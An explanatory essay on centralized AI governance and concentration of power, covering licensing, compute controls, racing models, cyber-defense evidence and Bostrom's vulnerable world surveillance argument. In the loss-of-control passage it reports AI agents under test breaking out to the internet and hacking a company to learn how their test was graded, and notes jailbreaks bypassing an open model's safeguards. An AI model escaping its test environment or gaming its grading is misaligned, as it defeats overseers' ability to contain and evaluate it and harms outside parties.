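# Centralized AI safety governance and the concentration of power

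## What centralized AI safety governance is, and what it means for power to concentrate

Centralized AI safety governance loosely refers to proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe by giving some authority control over who may build, hold or use the most capable AI systems. The authority might be a licensing agency, a registry of computer chips, an international inspectorate or a single government laboratory. Supporters mostly worry that someone could use AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon, or that people could lose the ability to correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. They argue that the more groups can build the most capable systems unchecked, the more likely one of them is to do something terrible or careless.

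Controls that keep dangerous AI away from most people leave it in the hands of a few, and any AI system powerful enough to be worth controlling is also powerful enough for those few to abuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that terrorists could use AI to kill millions and that an overreaction to this threat could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes how the risks change as large developers lose their lead. While the lead is large, trusted organizations can gain experience with powerful models and work out safety procedures before everyone has them, but small groups can also accumulate influence. Once the lead shrinks, power spreads to individuals, and so do dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons design.

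A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, which engineers often count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Much of the work happens in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text and other data. Compute appeals to regulators because inspectors can find and count the chips and data centers that supply it, so a rule can apply above a compute threshold. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and required developers planning a larger training run to notify the government and share their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required companies to run any particular test. The Trump administration revoked the order in January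 2025.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can refuse users or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight, and nobody can recall the copies.

### The levers

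The proposals use seven main policy tools, ordered here roughly from least to most restrictive. The order is only approximate because a strict version of an earlier tool can be more restrictive than a mild version of a later one.

1. Disclosure rules make developers publish or report information without requiring them to ask permission. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 belong here, all of them laws that Anthropic supported, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
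2. Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until an authority permits it. Amodei proposes something close to this, on the pattern of the US Federal Aviation Administration: outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks.
3. Limits on open weights bar developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models, or make them wait or pass tests first.
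4. Compute monitoring tracks who owns advanced chips and who rents them, so that an authority can notice a large training run. Some versions build the check into the chip.
5. Export controls stop companies from selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to rival countries. The United States applies such controls to China.
6. A pause halts the training of more capable models for a time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, and wants speed limits instead.
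7. A single AGI project lets one organization alone train the most capable models, nationally or worldwide. (AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work.) Hastings-Woodhouse examines a project under the US government and places it at the extreme end of a range of state control, while Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from a research organization, considers a joint project of several governments.

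Actual plans mix them. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 combines risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. It would give a government considerable power but still leave several companies building frontier models. Whether that counts as "centralized" depends on which of the word's several meanings is used.

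### One rule-maker, few developers, one owner

Centralized governance can mean that one body makes the rules for an industry without operating in it, as an aviation authority regulates every airline in its country but flies no passengers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) uses the term in roughly this sense, for independent oversight bodies with subpoena power and for legal duties on those who deploy AI. It says these bodies are meant to prevent destabilizing concentrations of power. It also warns against too much centralization, because a lone authority is a single point of failure and can lose its legitimacy when it errs.

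A market with few developers is a different thing, and it can arise without anyone planning it, as training runs get more expensive and smaller firms drop out. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that rising costs alone would lead to a monopoly. Suppose training AGI costs C and the whole market is worth R in revenue. If R is more than twice C, two projects can split the revenue evenly and both cover their costs, so a second firm has a reason to enter. This assumes that competition doesn't reduce total revenue, as a price war would. Still, it shows why rising costs alone would tend to leave fewer developers, but not necessarily only one.

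Hadshar and Davidson use "centralizing" to mean that just one project does the pre-training. Several developers who all need a regulator's approval before a large training run do not count as centralized, however strict the regulator is. Heavy government involvement through defense contracts or public-private partnerships does not count either.

This narrower usage is more helpful because most of the ways Forethought expects a single project to concentrate power depend on the absence of rivals. A single project would amass more resources than any one of several competitors. No other developer would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its malpractice. Without price competition, the rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI. The project would also be closer to the government than any one of several projects could be, partly because officials, including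 the president, have limited attention. A licensing agency over many firms has its own dangers, including, by some accounts, that large companies would bend it to their advantage, but it does not remove the rivals.

It can, however, be a step towards removing them. An agency that grants only one license has in effect created a single project. Control of compute could have the same result without any change in ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a US president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive direct scarce supplies to national defense, to reserve so much computing capacity for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The three arrangements are therefore separate, but critics can reasonably ask what a licensing power might become.

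### Who gains the power, and over whom

Power is concentrated when a few people can impose their will on others with few effective checks. Nine judges on a supreme court are few, but their power is checked because other institutions appoint them and legislatures can often change the laws they interpret. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes an extreme case in which a tiny number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in a powerful country would fall short of that. Today, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

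Some warnings about concentrated power assume, without enough argument, that control by a few will lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. That seems right, and people who predict catastrophe from the spread of AI should give a similar explanation.

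It also matters who gains the power. A state, for example, may gain it over its citizens. Autocracies have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Amodei fears that AI could do the surveillance and enforcement without them. Safety measures can directly add to this danger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that a government could use controls built into chips to monitor legitimate research, or deny people access to computing for political reasons. It recommends that no government, vendor or regulator have sole authority over enforcement.

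Companies may gain power over the public. They have data centers, expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether such companies should police themselves at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

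One country may also gain power over others. Amodei doubts that a country's rivals could defend themselves if its military controlled AI far more advanced than theirs. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI, whether it belongs to a company, a country or a coalition, could become a world government in practice if AI then improves fast enough.

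Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and finally AI companies. He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to discuss the danger from AI companies, and readers may reasonably give less weight to where he ranks them. The ranking matters for policy because a measure against one holder of power can strengthen another. 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Export controls also hold back a rival state while lengthening the lead of the country that imposes them.

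### Ten firms with a regulator, two firms without

In a country where ten firms train frontier models and one strict regulator must approve every release, rule-making is centralized but development and ownership are not. If one firm secretly trained its model to favor the firm's founder, the other nine would have the skill to find out and a commercial reason to say so. A customer turned away by one firm could try the others. But the regulator alone can block a release. An official could withhold approval from a firm whose owner criticizes the government, or grant it in return for data about the firm's users. How far officials could abuse this power depends on the courts and on how narrowly the law defines the grounds for refusal. Amodei would let the government block a model only for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up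 the others) and would add protections against political favoritism.

A country with two AI firms and no AI regulator has hardly any AI governance, so nobody would call its governance centralized. Yet a merger, a bankruptcy or a decisive research lead would leave the most capable AI with a single owner, and only ordinary competition law could prevent the merger. Each firm has a rival with a reason to expose it, which is a real check. But two firms can agree far more easily than ten to keep quiet about a danger that both have found in their products, and no official has the right to ask them about it. Other countries are in an even weaker position, because if both firms answer to the same government, that government can decide who abroad gets access.

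The two-firm country is much nearer to a monopoly on ownership of the most capable AI, though someone who equates regulation with centralization will call the ten-firm country the centralized one. The ten-firm country would not always be the better place to live. If its regulator answered to a president who jails opponents, many people would prefer the risks of the two-firm country.

### Where frontier capability sits in late 2026

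The real distribution lies between these cases, nearer to the second. A few US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the leading closed models, whose weights they do not release. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

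Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a capability index. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

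The gap between open models and the best closed ones depends on the measure. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites an index on which Kimi, at its launch in October, scored below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and above the best models then available from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a wider gap in hacking ability. Its *Open-weight models* put that gap at six to seven months in October 2026, while Epoch AI's average for general capability was four months in the first part of the year. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

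All these figures compare publicly available models. The companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between a leading laboratory's best model and the best model anyone can download is probably larger. The public gap also matters to regulators, because a rule that covered closed American models but not the Chinese developers who publish their weights would keep a given capability out of general circulation for perhaps three to seven months.

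## How risk changes with the number of actors who control advanced AI

Much of the dispute over centralized control of AI is about whether catastrophe becomes more or less likely as more organizations have the weights of advanced models. A merger of two developers reduces the number of these organizations by one, while a developer that publishes its weights may add thousands in a day.

The argument for few holders:

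1. Any holder of sufficiently advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse, by accident or by cutting corners to keep up with rivals.
2. The holders' crimes and mistakes are at least partly independent, so each new holder adds a chance of one.
3. One catastrophe is enough, because the other holders can't reliably stop it or repair the damage.
4. So, other things equal, fewer holders are safer.

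The argument for many holders:

1. A holder without rivals could use advanced AI to dominate everyone else, and some holders would.
2. Others with comparable AI can resist such a holder, expose its plans or offer people an alternative.
3. Domination backed by advanced AI would be very hard to undo.
4. So, other things equal, each new holder makes the world safer.

Both arguments can be sound, because they concern different disasters. Adding a tenth holder might make an engineered pandemic more likely and a dictatorship less likely. The argument for few holders is most open to doubt in assuming that the other holders couldn't stop a catastrophe caused by one of them. That assumption is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which holds that some technology may let almost anyone devastate civilization. The argument for many holders assumes that they will oppose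 one another, which they may not do if they are allies or answer to the same government.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more actors in control of advanced AI can raise the risk even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing research that might help both vaccine makers and bioweapons makers. Each member acts if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose optimism is badly mistaken.

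Let V* be the true value of the action, and let each agent's estimate be V* plus a random error. If V* is negative, an agent wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. The probability that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1. This probability is then 16% with one agent, about 50% with four, and 58% with five.

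Bostrom and colleagues assume that all actors are altruistic, that their errors are independent, and that the action has the same value whoever takes it. The last assumption is fairly accurate for publishing model weights, since the copies are identical whoever releases them, but much less accurate for building a powerful system and keeping it, because the outcome then depends on who owns it. It is also doubtful that errors are independent, because AI developers read the same papers and hire from one another.

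The unilateralist's curse is a reason for the holders of advanced AI to decide together, though it is often taken as a reason to have few holders. In the five-agent case, letting one agent chosen in advance (the tallest, in the paper's example) decide for everyone cuts the error rate from 58% to 16%. A majority vote cuts it to about 3%, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake. A monopolist, like the agent chosen in advance, avoids the curse but still makes its own errors.

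Giving every member of a group a veto lets the most pessimistic member decide, so the group will turn down too many good ideas. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example, and an AI treaty that required every signatory's consent to each decision would have the same problem.

Agents who understand the curse can also correct for it by requiring stronger evidence before they act alone. In one version of the model, where an action's true value is as likely to be positive as negative, an agent should act only if its estimate of that value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw that afflicts all agents. The objection is correct, but to make the adjustment, each agent must know roughly how many others there are and how unreliable its own judgment is. Bostrom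 and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

A more troubling objection is that past unilateralists may have done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so deferential that some excess of independence helped. In AI development, the objection has some force for whistleblowers and dissenting researchers, but much less for publishing a model that could help design a pathogen, because one mistake there might outweigh many useful acts of defiance.

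### Racing

Competition can increase the number of actors who control advanced AI and also make each one more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

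In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both set to 1, the risk rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster by reducing its own safety.

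Enmity and the number of teams appear in that formula only as a product. Halving the enmity between teams therefore reduces risk by the same amount as halving the number of teams, and it doesn't give anyone a monopoly.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing to the runner-up. Extra teams tend to narrow the gap between those two, and with the same settings the risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. But if each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, so that skill matters far more than risk-taking, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

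Today's developers can compare one another's released models on public benchmarks but can't see the unreleased ones, so they fall somewhere between the last two cases. The percentages depend on arbitrary settings. The model also leaves out regulators and customers, and assumes that the first team to finish gets everything. Hadshar and Davidson, who doubt the case for a single Western project mainly because of concentration of power, point out that rivals may also compete to be safer. A firm that sells to hospitals and banks has some reason to do that, though less if it expects the winner to take the whole market.

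### A worked example

The two kinds of risk can be compared using illustrative numbers. Suppose each of N holders has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the risk of one holder dominating the rest is 10% divided by N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (0.99)^N. Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, since both could happen.

| Holders | Catastrophe, at 1% each | Domination | Sum | Sum, at 0.1% each |
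|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.1% | 63.5% | 9.6% |

The safest number of holders is roughly the square root of D/p, where D is the domination risk with a single holder and p is each holder's risk of catastrophe. If D is 10%, the safest number is three when p is 1% and ten when p is 0.1%. If D and p are both 1%, the safest number is one. Nobody knows either figure to within a factor of ten, so there is good reason to distrust confident claims about the right number of AI developers.

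The example also leaves out several things that could change the answer, including defense. If other holders can detect and block an attack, each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe falls as the number of holders rises, which weakens the case for having few holders.

Failures may also be correlated. Developers train similar models by similar methods, so a hidden flaw in one may well be present in all. If half of each holder's 1% risk came from a flaw that would strike either every holder or none, the best number of holders would rise from three to four or five, which are almost equally good. If all of the risk came from such a flaw, extra holders would add no risk of catastrophe, though they might be no help when the flaw struck. There is some evidence that models overlap in what they can do. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains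 that when one model finds a software flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

Rules can lower the risk per holder without changing the number of holders. With three holders, cutting each one's risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the total from 6.3% to 3.6%. If each holder's risk stayed at 1%, changing the number of holders could not reduce the total as much. This favors testing and security requirements over a monopoly, provided the rules work and whoever enforces them doesn't become a new source of domination.

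Finally, dividing the domination risk by N assumes that all N actors are equally powerful. If one of ten developers is years ahead of the others, the risk may be almost as high as with a single developer.

### The disagreements that decide the matter

The choice between few and many holders turns on six disagreements, most of them about facts.

1. Does attack outpace defense? People who want few holders think an attacker needs only one gap while defenders must close them all. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy*, replies that in cybersecurity there are far more defenders than attackers, that they have more computing power, and that they can check software before releasing it. On this view restrictions mostly deprive defenders, since attackers can use open-weight models that nobody monitors.

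2. How likely is loss of control? If even careful developers may lose control of their systems, every holder is dangerous whatever its intentions. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents that were undergoing a test reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers largely saw such incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. If Thallam is right, ordinary rules could make many holders tolerable. If the alignment researchers are right, fewer holders would help, but a single project could lose control too.

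3. How concentrated will power become if nobody intervenes? Many of those who want more holders think AI concentrates power by default, and that governments shouldn't add to it. Some on the other side accept the forecast and conclude that a monopoly is coming anyway, so it had better be a planned and accountable one. Others expect competition to last, which would make domination a smaller worry.

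4. Can controls hold as capability spreads? Skeptics point out that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and that controls bind mainly the people who obey them. Supporters answer that even a short delay is useful if defenders spend it well.

5. Which error is easier to reverse? Supporters of few holders say that governments can break up a monopoly, while nobody can recall published weights or undo a pandemic. Supporters of many holders say that societies have recovered from terrible disasters, but that a regime with AI to do its policing might never fall.

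6. Are states or companies more to be trusted? A plan for few holders has to trust somebody. Those who prefer states point to elections and courts, and those who prefer companies point out that states already have armies and police. People who want many holders tend to distrust both.

The last two are partly matters of value, and neither has a good historical test, but there is now a good deal of evidence on attack and defense.

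### Attack and defense in 2026

Both attackers and defenders already use AI widely in cybersecurity. According to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly known software flaws, listed as CVEs, in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

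Even at that steady share, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total doubles. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google, using a narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. The percentage may also be unreliable. The people who run Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, decline to divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organizations may now issue CVE numbers, which would inflate the total.

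Fixes have lagged well behind discovery. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a model with unusual hacking ability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) put the number of flaws reported to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software at 5,087, of which 629, about one in eight, had confirmed patches. The fix rate in Anthropic's public ledger is much lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the ledger listed 37,966 possible flaws by November 2, with only 217 marked as fixed, and that it had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September. The ledger makes the project look worse than it was, partly because most of the findings had not yet become public. It also covers only open-source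 software, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed quietly in their own products.

Attackers move fast once a flaw is public. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In November, VulnCheck put decoy copies of a medical records system online, and attacks began within 24 hours of the system's flaws receiving CVE numbers (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). The decoys were deliberately vulnerable, so they show how quickly attackers work but not how many clinics were harmed.

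In response, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027. It reasons that a flaw no longer stays private for months when other models can find it. Users will learn about flaws sooner, but maintainers who are already behind will be under more pressure.

Glasswing also tested whether restricting a model gives defenders useful time. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Most of the flaws were still unfixed about five months after Anthropic announced its model, when the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks on its own. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated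 tests. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the dates are on record.

The record so far doesn't fully support either camp. Defenders have found far more flaws than attackers have used, roughly as Saxe's argument would predict, but exploitation is rising and repair depends on overworked people. After a run of critical disclosures in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered earlier doubts about the danger but took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Software is also relatively easy to defend, because a finished patch can reach millions of machines in a day. A vaccine against an engineered virus would take far longer to make and distribute, so even a clear win for defenders in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that it is safe for many actors to control advanced AI where biology is concerned.

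## The vulnerable world argument for global surveillance

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that if someone invents a weapon that is cheap, easy to make and almost impossible to defend against, surviving it might require constant surveillance of everyone and a global authority that can overrule states. The argument is about technology in general, but AI could help individuals make such weapons, and the race to build powerful AI could itself be one of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes.

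### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it has no way to undo an invention.

Nuclear weapons were a gray ball because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough, governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

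The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that are extremely likely to bring about civilization's devastation, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

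1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

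A black ball could do its damage in four ways:

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes").** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. A germ that five semi-skilled people could make in a year would qualify if a single release could kill billions. A small atomic bomb that took the same effort might not.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike").** Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, missile submarines let each superpower retaliate after any attack. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a strong reason to strike first.
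- **Type-2b ("worse global warming").** Huge numbers of people each do slight harm for ordinary reasons, and the total is devastating. Burning fossil fuels might have been like this if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets").** A technology has a hidden danger, and responsible people set it off by accident. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Scientists have made errors of this sort on a smaller scale: a 1954 American bomb test produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't react.

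Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible Type-2a case, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless competitor.

### Two remedies and the freedom tag

Bostrom has little hope for two of the four possible ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Changing human motives would hardly help against weapons that are easy to make, because a few people willing to kill might be enough to cause mass deaths. The other two are preventive policing, which would stop almost any individual from carrying out a mass killing, and global governance, which would force states to cooperate on the most serious matters.

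Some dangers would require both close policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that declined to watch its citizens closely, even out of respect for their privacy, would endanger all the others. Global governance would be needed to compel that country to police its citizens.

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and people and programs monitor the officers for abuse.

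Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the tag cost about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion. The $140 is a price at which the system would become affordable, not an estimate of its cost today. Bostrom expects cameras, storage and computing to become cheap enough soon, and suggests that savings on ordinary crime could cover the expense.

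Bostrom doesn't recommend building a global surveillance system. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that if the world is vulnerable, only much stronger policing and global governance would give general protection. The possibility that the world is vulnerable is therefore one reason to want them, and the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger that reason is. The paper doesn't settle whether it outweighs the dangers. Its immediate suggestions are much milder, such as background checks for workers in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines.

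Bostrom comes closer to advocacy, however, when he discusses timing. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. One solution would be to build the system in advance and leave it largely unused. He concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it.

### Is there a black ball?

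Bostrom knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions. The lack of examples is evidence, because an event that killed 15% of humanity would have left plenty of survivors to record it, but it covers only technologies that people have already tried. There is less doubt about motive, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The uncertainty is mostly about how easy such weapons could become to obtain.

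In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Another weakness is that the hypothesis gives no date. "At some point" could mean in ten years or in a thousand. A black ball centuries away would be a poor reason to install cameras now, because the surveillance could go wrong long before it became useful. Anyone who uses the argument to justify a particular AI policy needs separate evidence that the danger is near.

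### Looking for 100 killers among a billion people

Even if weapons of mass killing become easy to make, surveillance would still have to identify the people who would use them. Suppose, for illustration, that a population of one billion includes 100 would-be mass killers, and that an automated screen flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 would-be killers and about a million innocent people, so a flagged person would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a would-be killer.

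Follow-up checks can greatly improve this. The table assumes that each further check also correctly flags 99% of the killers who reach it. In the third column, the errors are independent, so each further check wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent people who reach it. In the last column, each wrongly flags 10%.

| Checks | Killers still flagged | Innocent people flagged, independent errors | Innocent people flagged, related errors |
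|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 98 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 10,000 |

The last column is more realistic, because a microbiologist or a crime novelist whose behavior the software flags may well alarm the officer who watches the recording too. Three checks would then leave about 100 innocent people for every killer. Bostrom guesses that the public would strongly support imprisoning people at that ratio once attackers had destroyed a few great cities. He also mentions a milder policy that would be much easier to defend, which is only to stop suspects from buying certain laboratory equipment.

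The tag would run continuously, so false alarms would accumulate. If 0.1% is the daily rate of false alarms, the first check flags a million innocent people every day, and the average person about once every three years. The 99% detection rate is also optimistic, because there have been too few people intent on destroying civilization to train or test such a screen on. As Bostrom acknowledges, much depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and whether the preparations look different from lawful work.

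Each check also misses one killer, so three of the 100 escape. That would be tolerable if each could kill a thousand people, but not if each could kill a billion. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would then reduce the risk by only about 8%, in line with Bostrom's guess of 5% or 10%. Stopping 99% of them would reduce it by about half. Even intrusive surveillance that worked as well as anyone could reasonably hope could therefore leave much of the danger in place.

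### The danger from the watchers

The people who run such a system would have extraordinary power, and Bostrom acknowledges several ways the system could go wrong. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and a majority could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Better domestic control could also make war more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Surveillance on this scale might also radicalize people who resent it, leading some to attempt the kind of attacks it is meant to prevent.

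As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests requiring the consent of several independent parties before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information they legitimately need. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that trying to prevent a catastrophe could cause a greater one. His essay "The Totalitarian Threat" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited (80,000 Hours, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*). In a 2005 preview of the essay on the economics site Econlib, Caplan wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. China allowed people fairly normal lives after Mao died.

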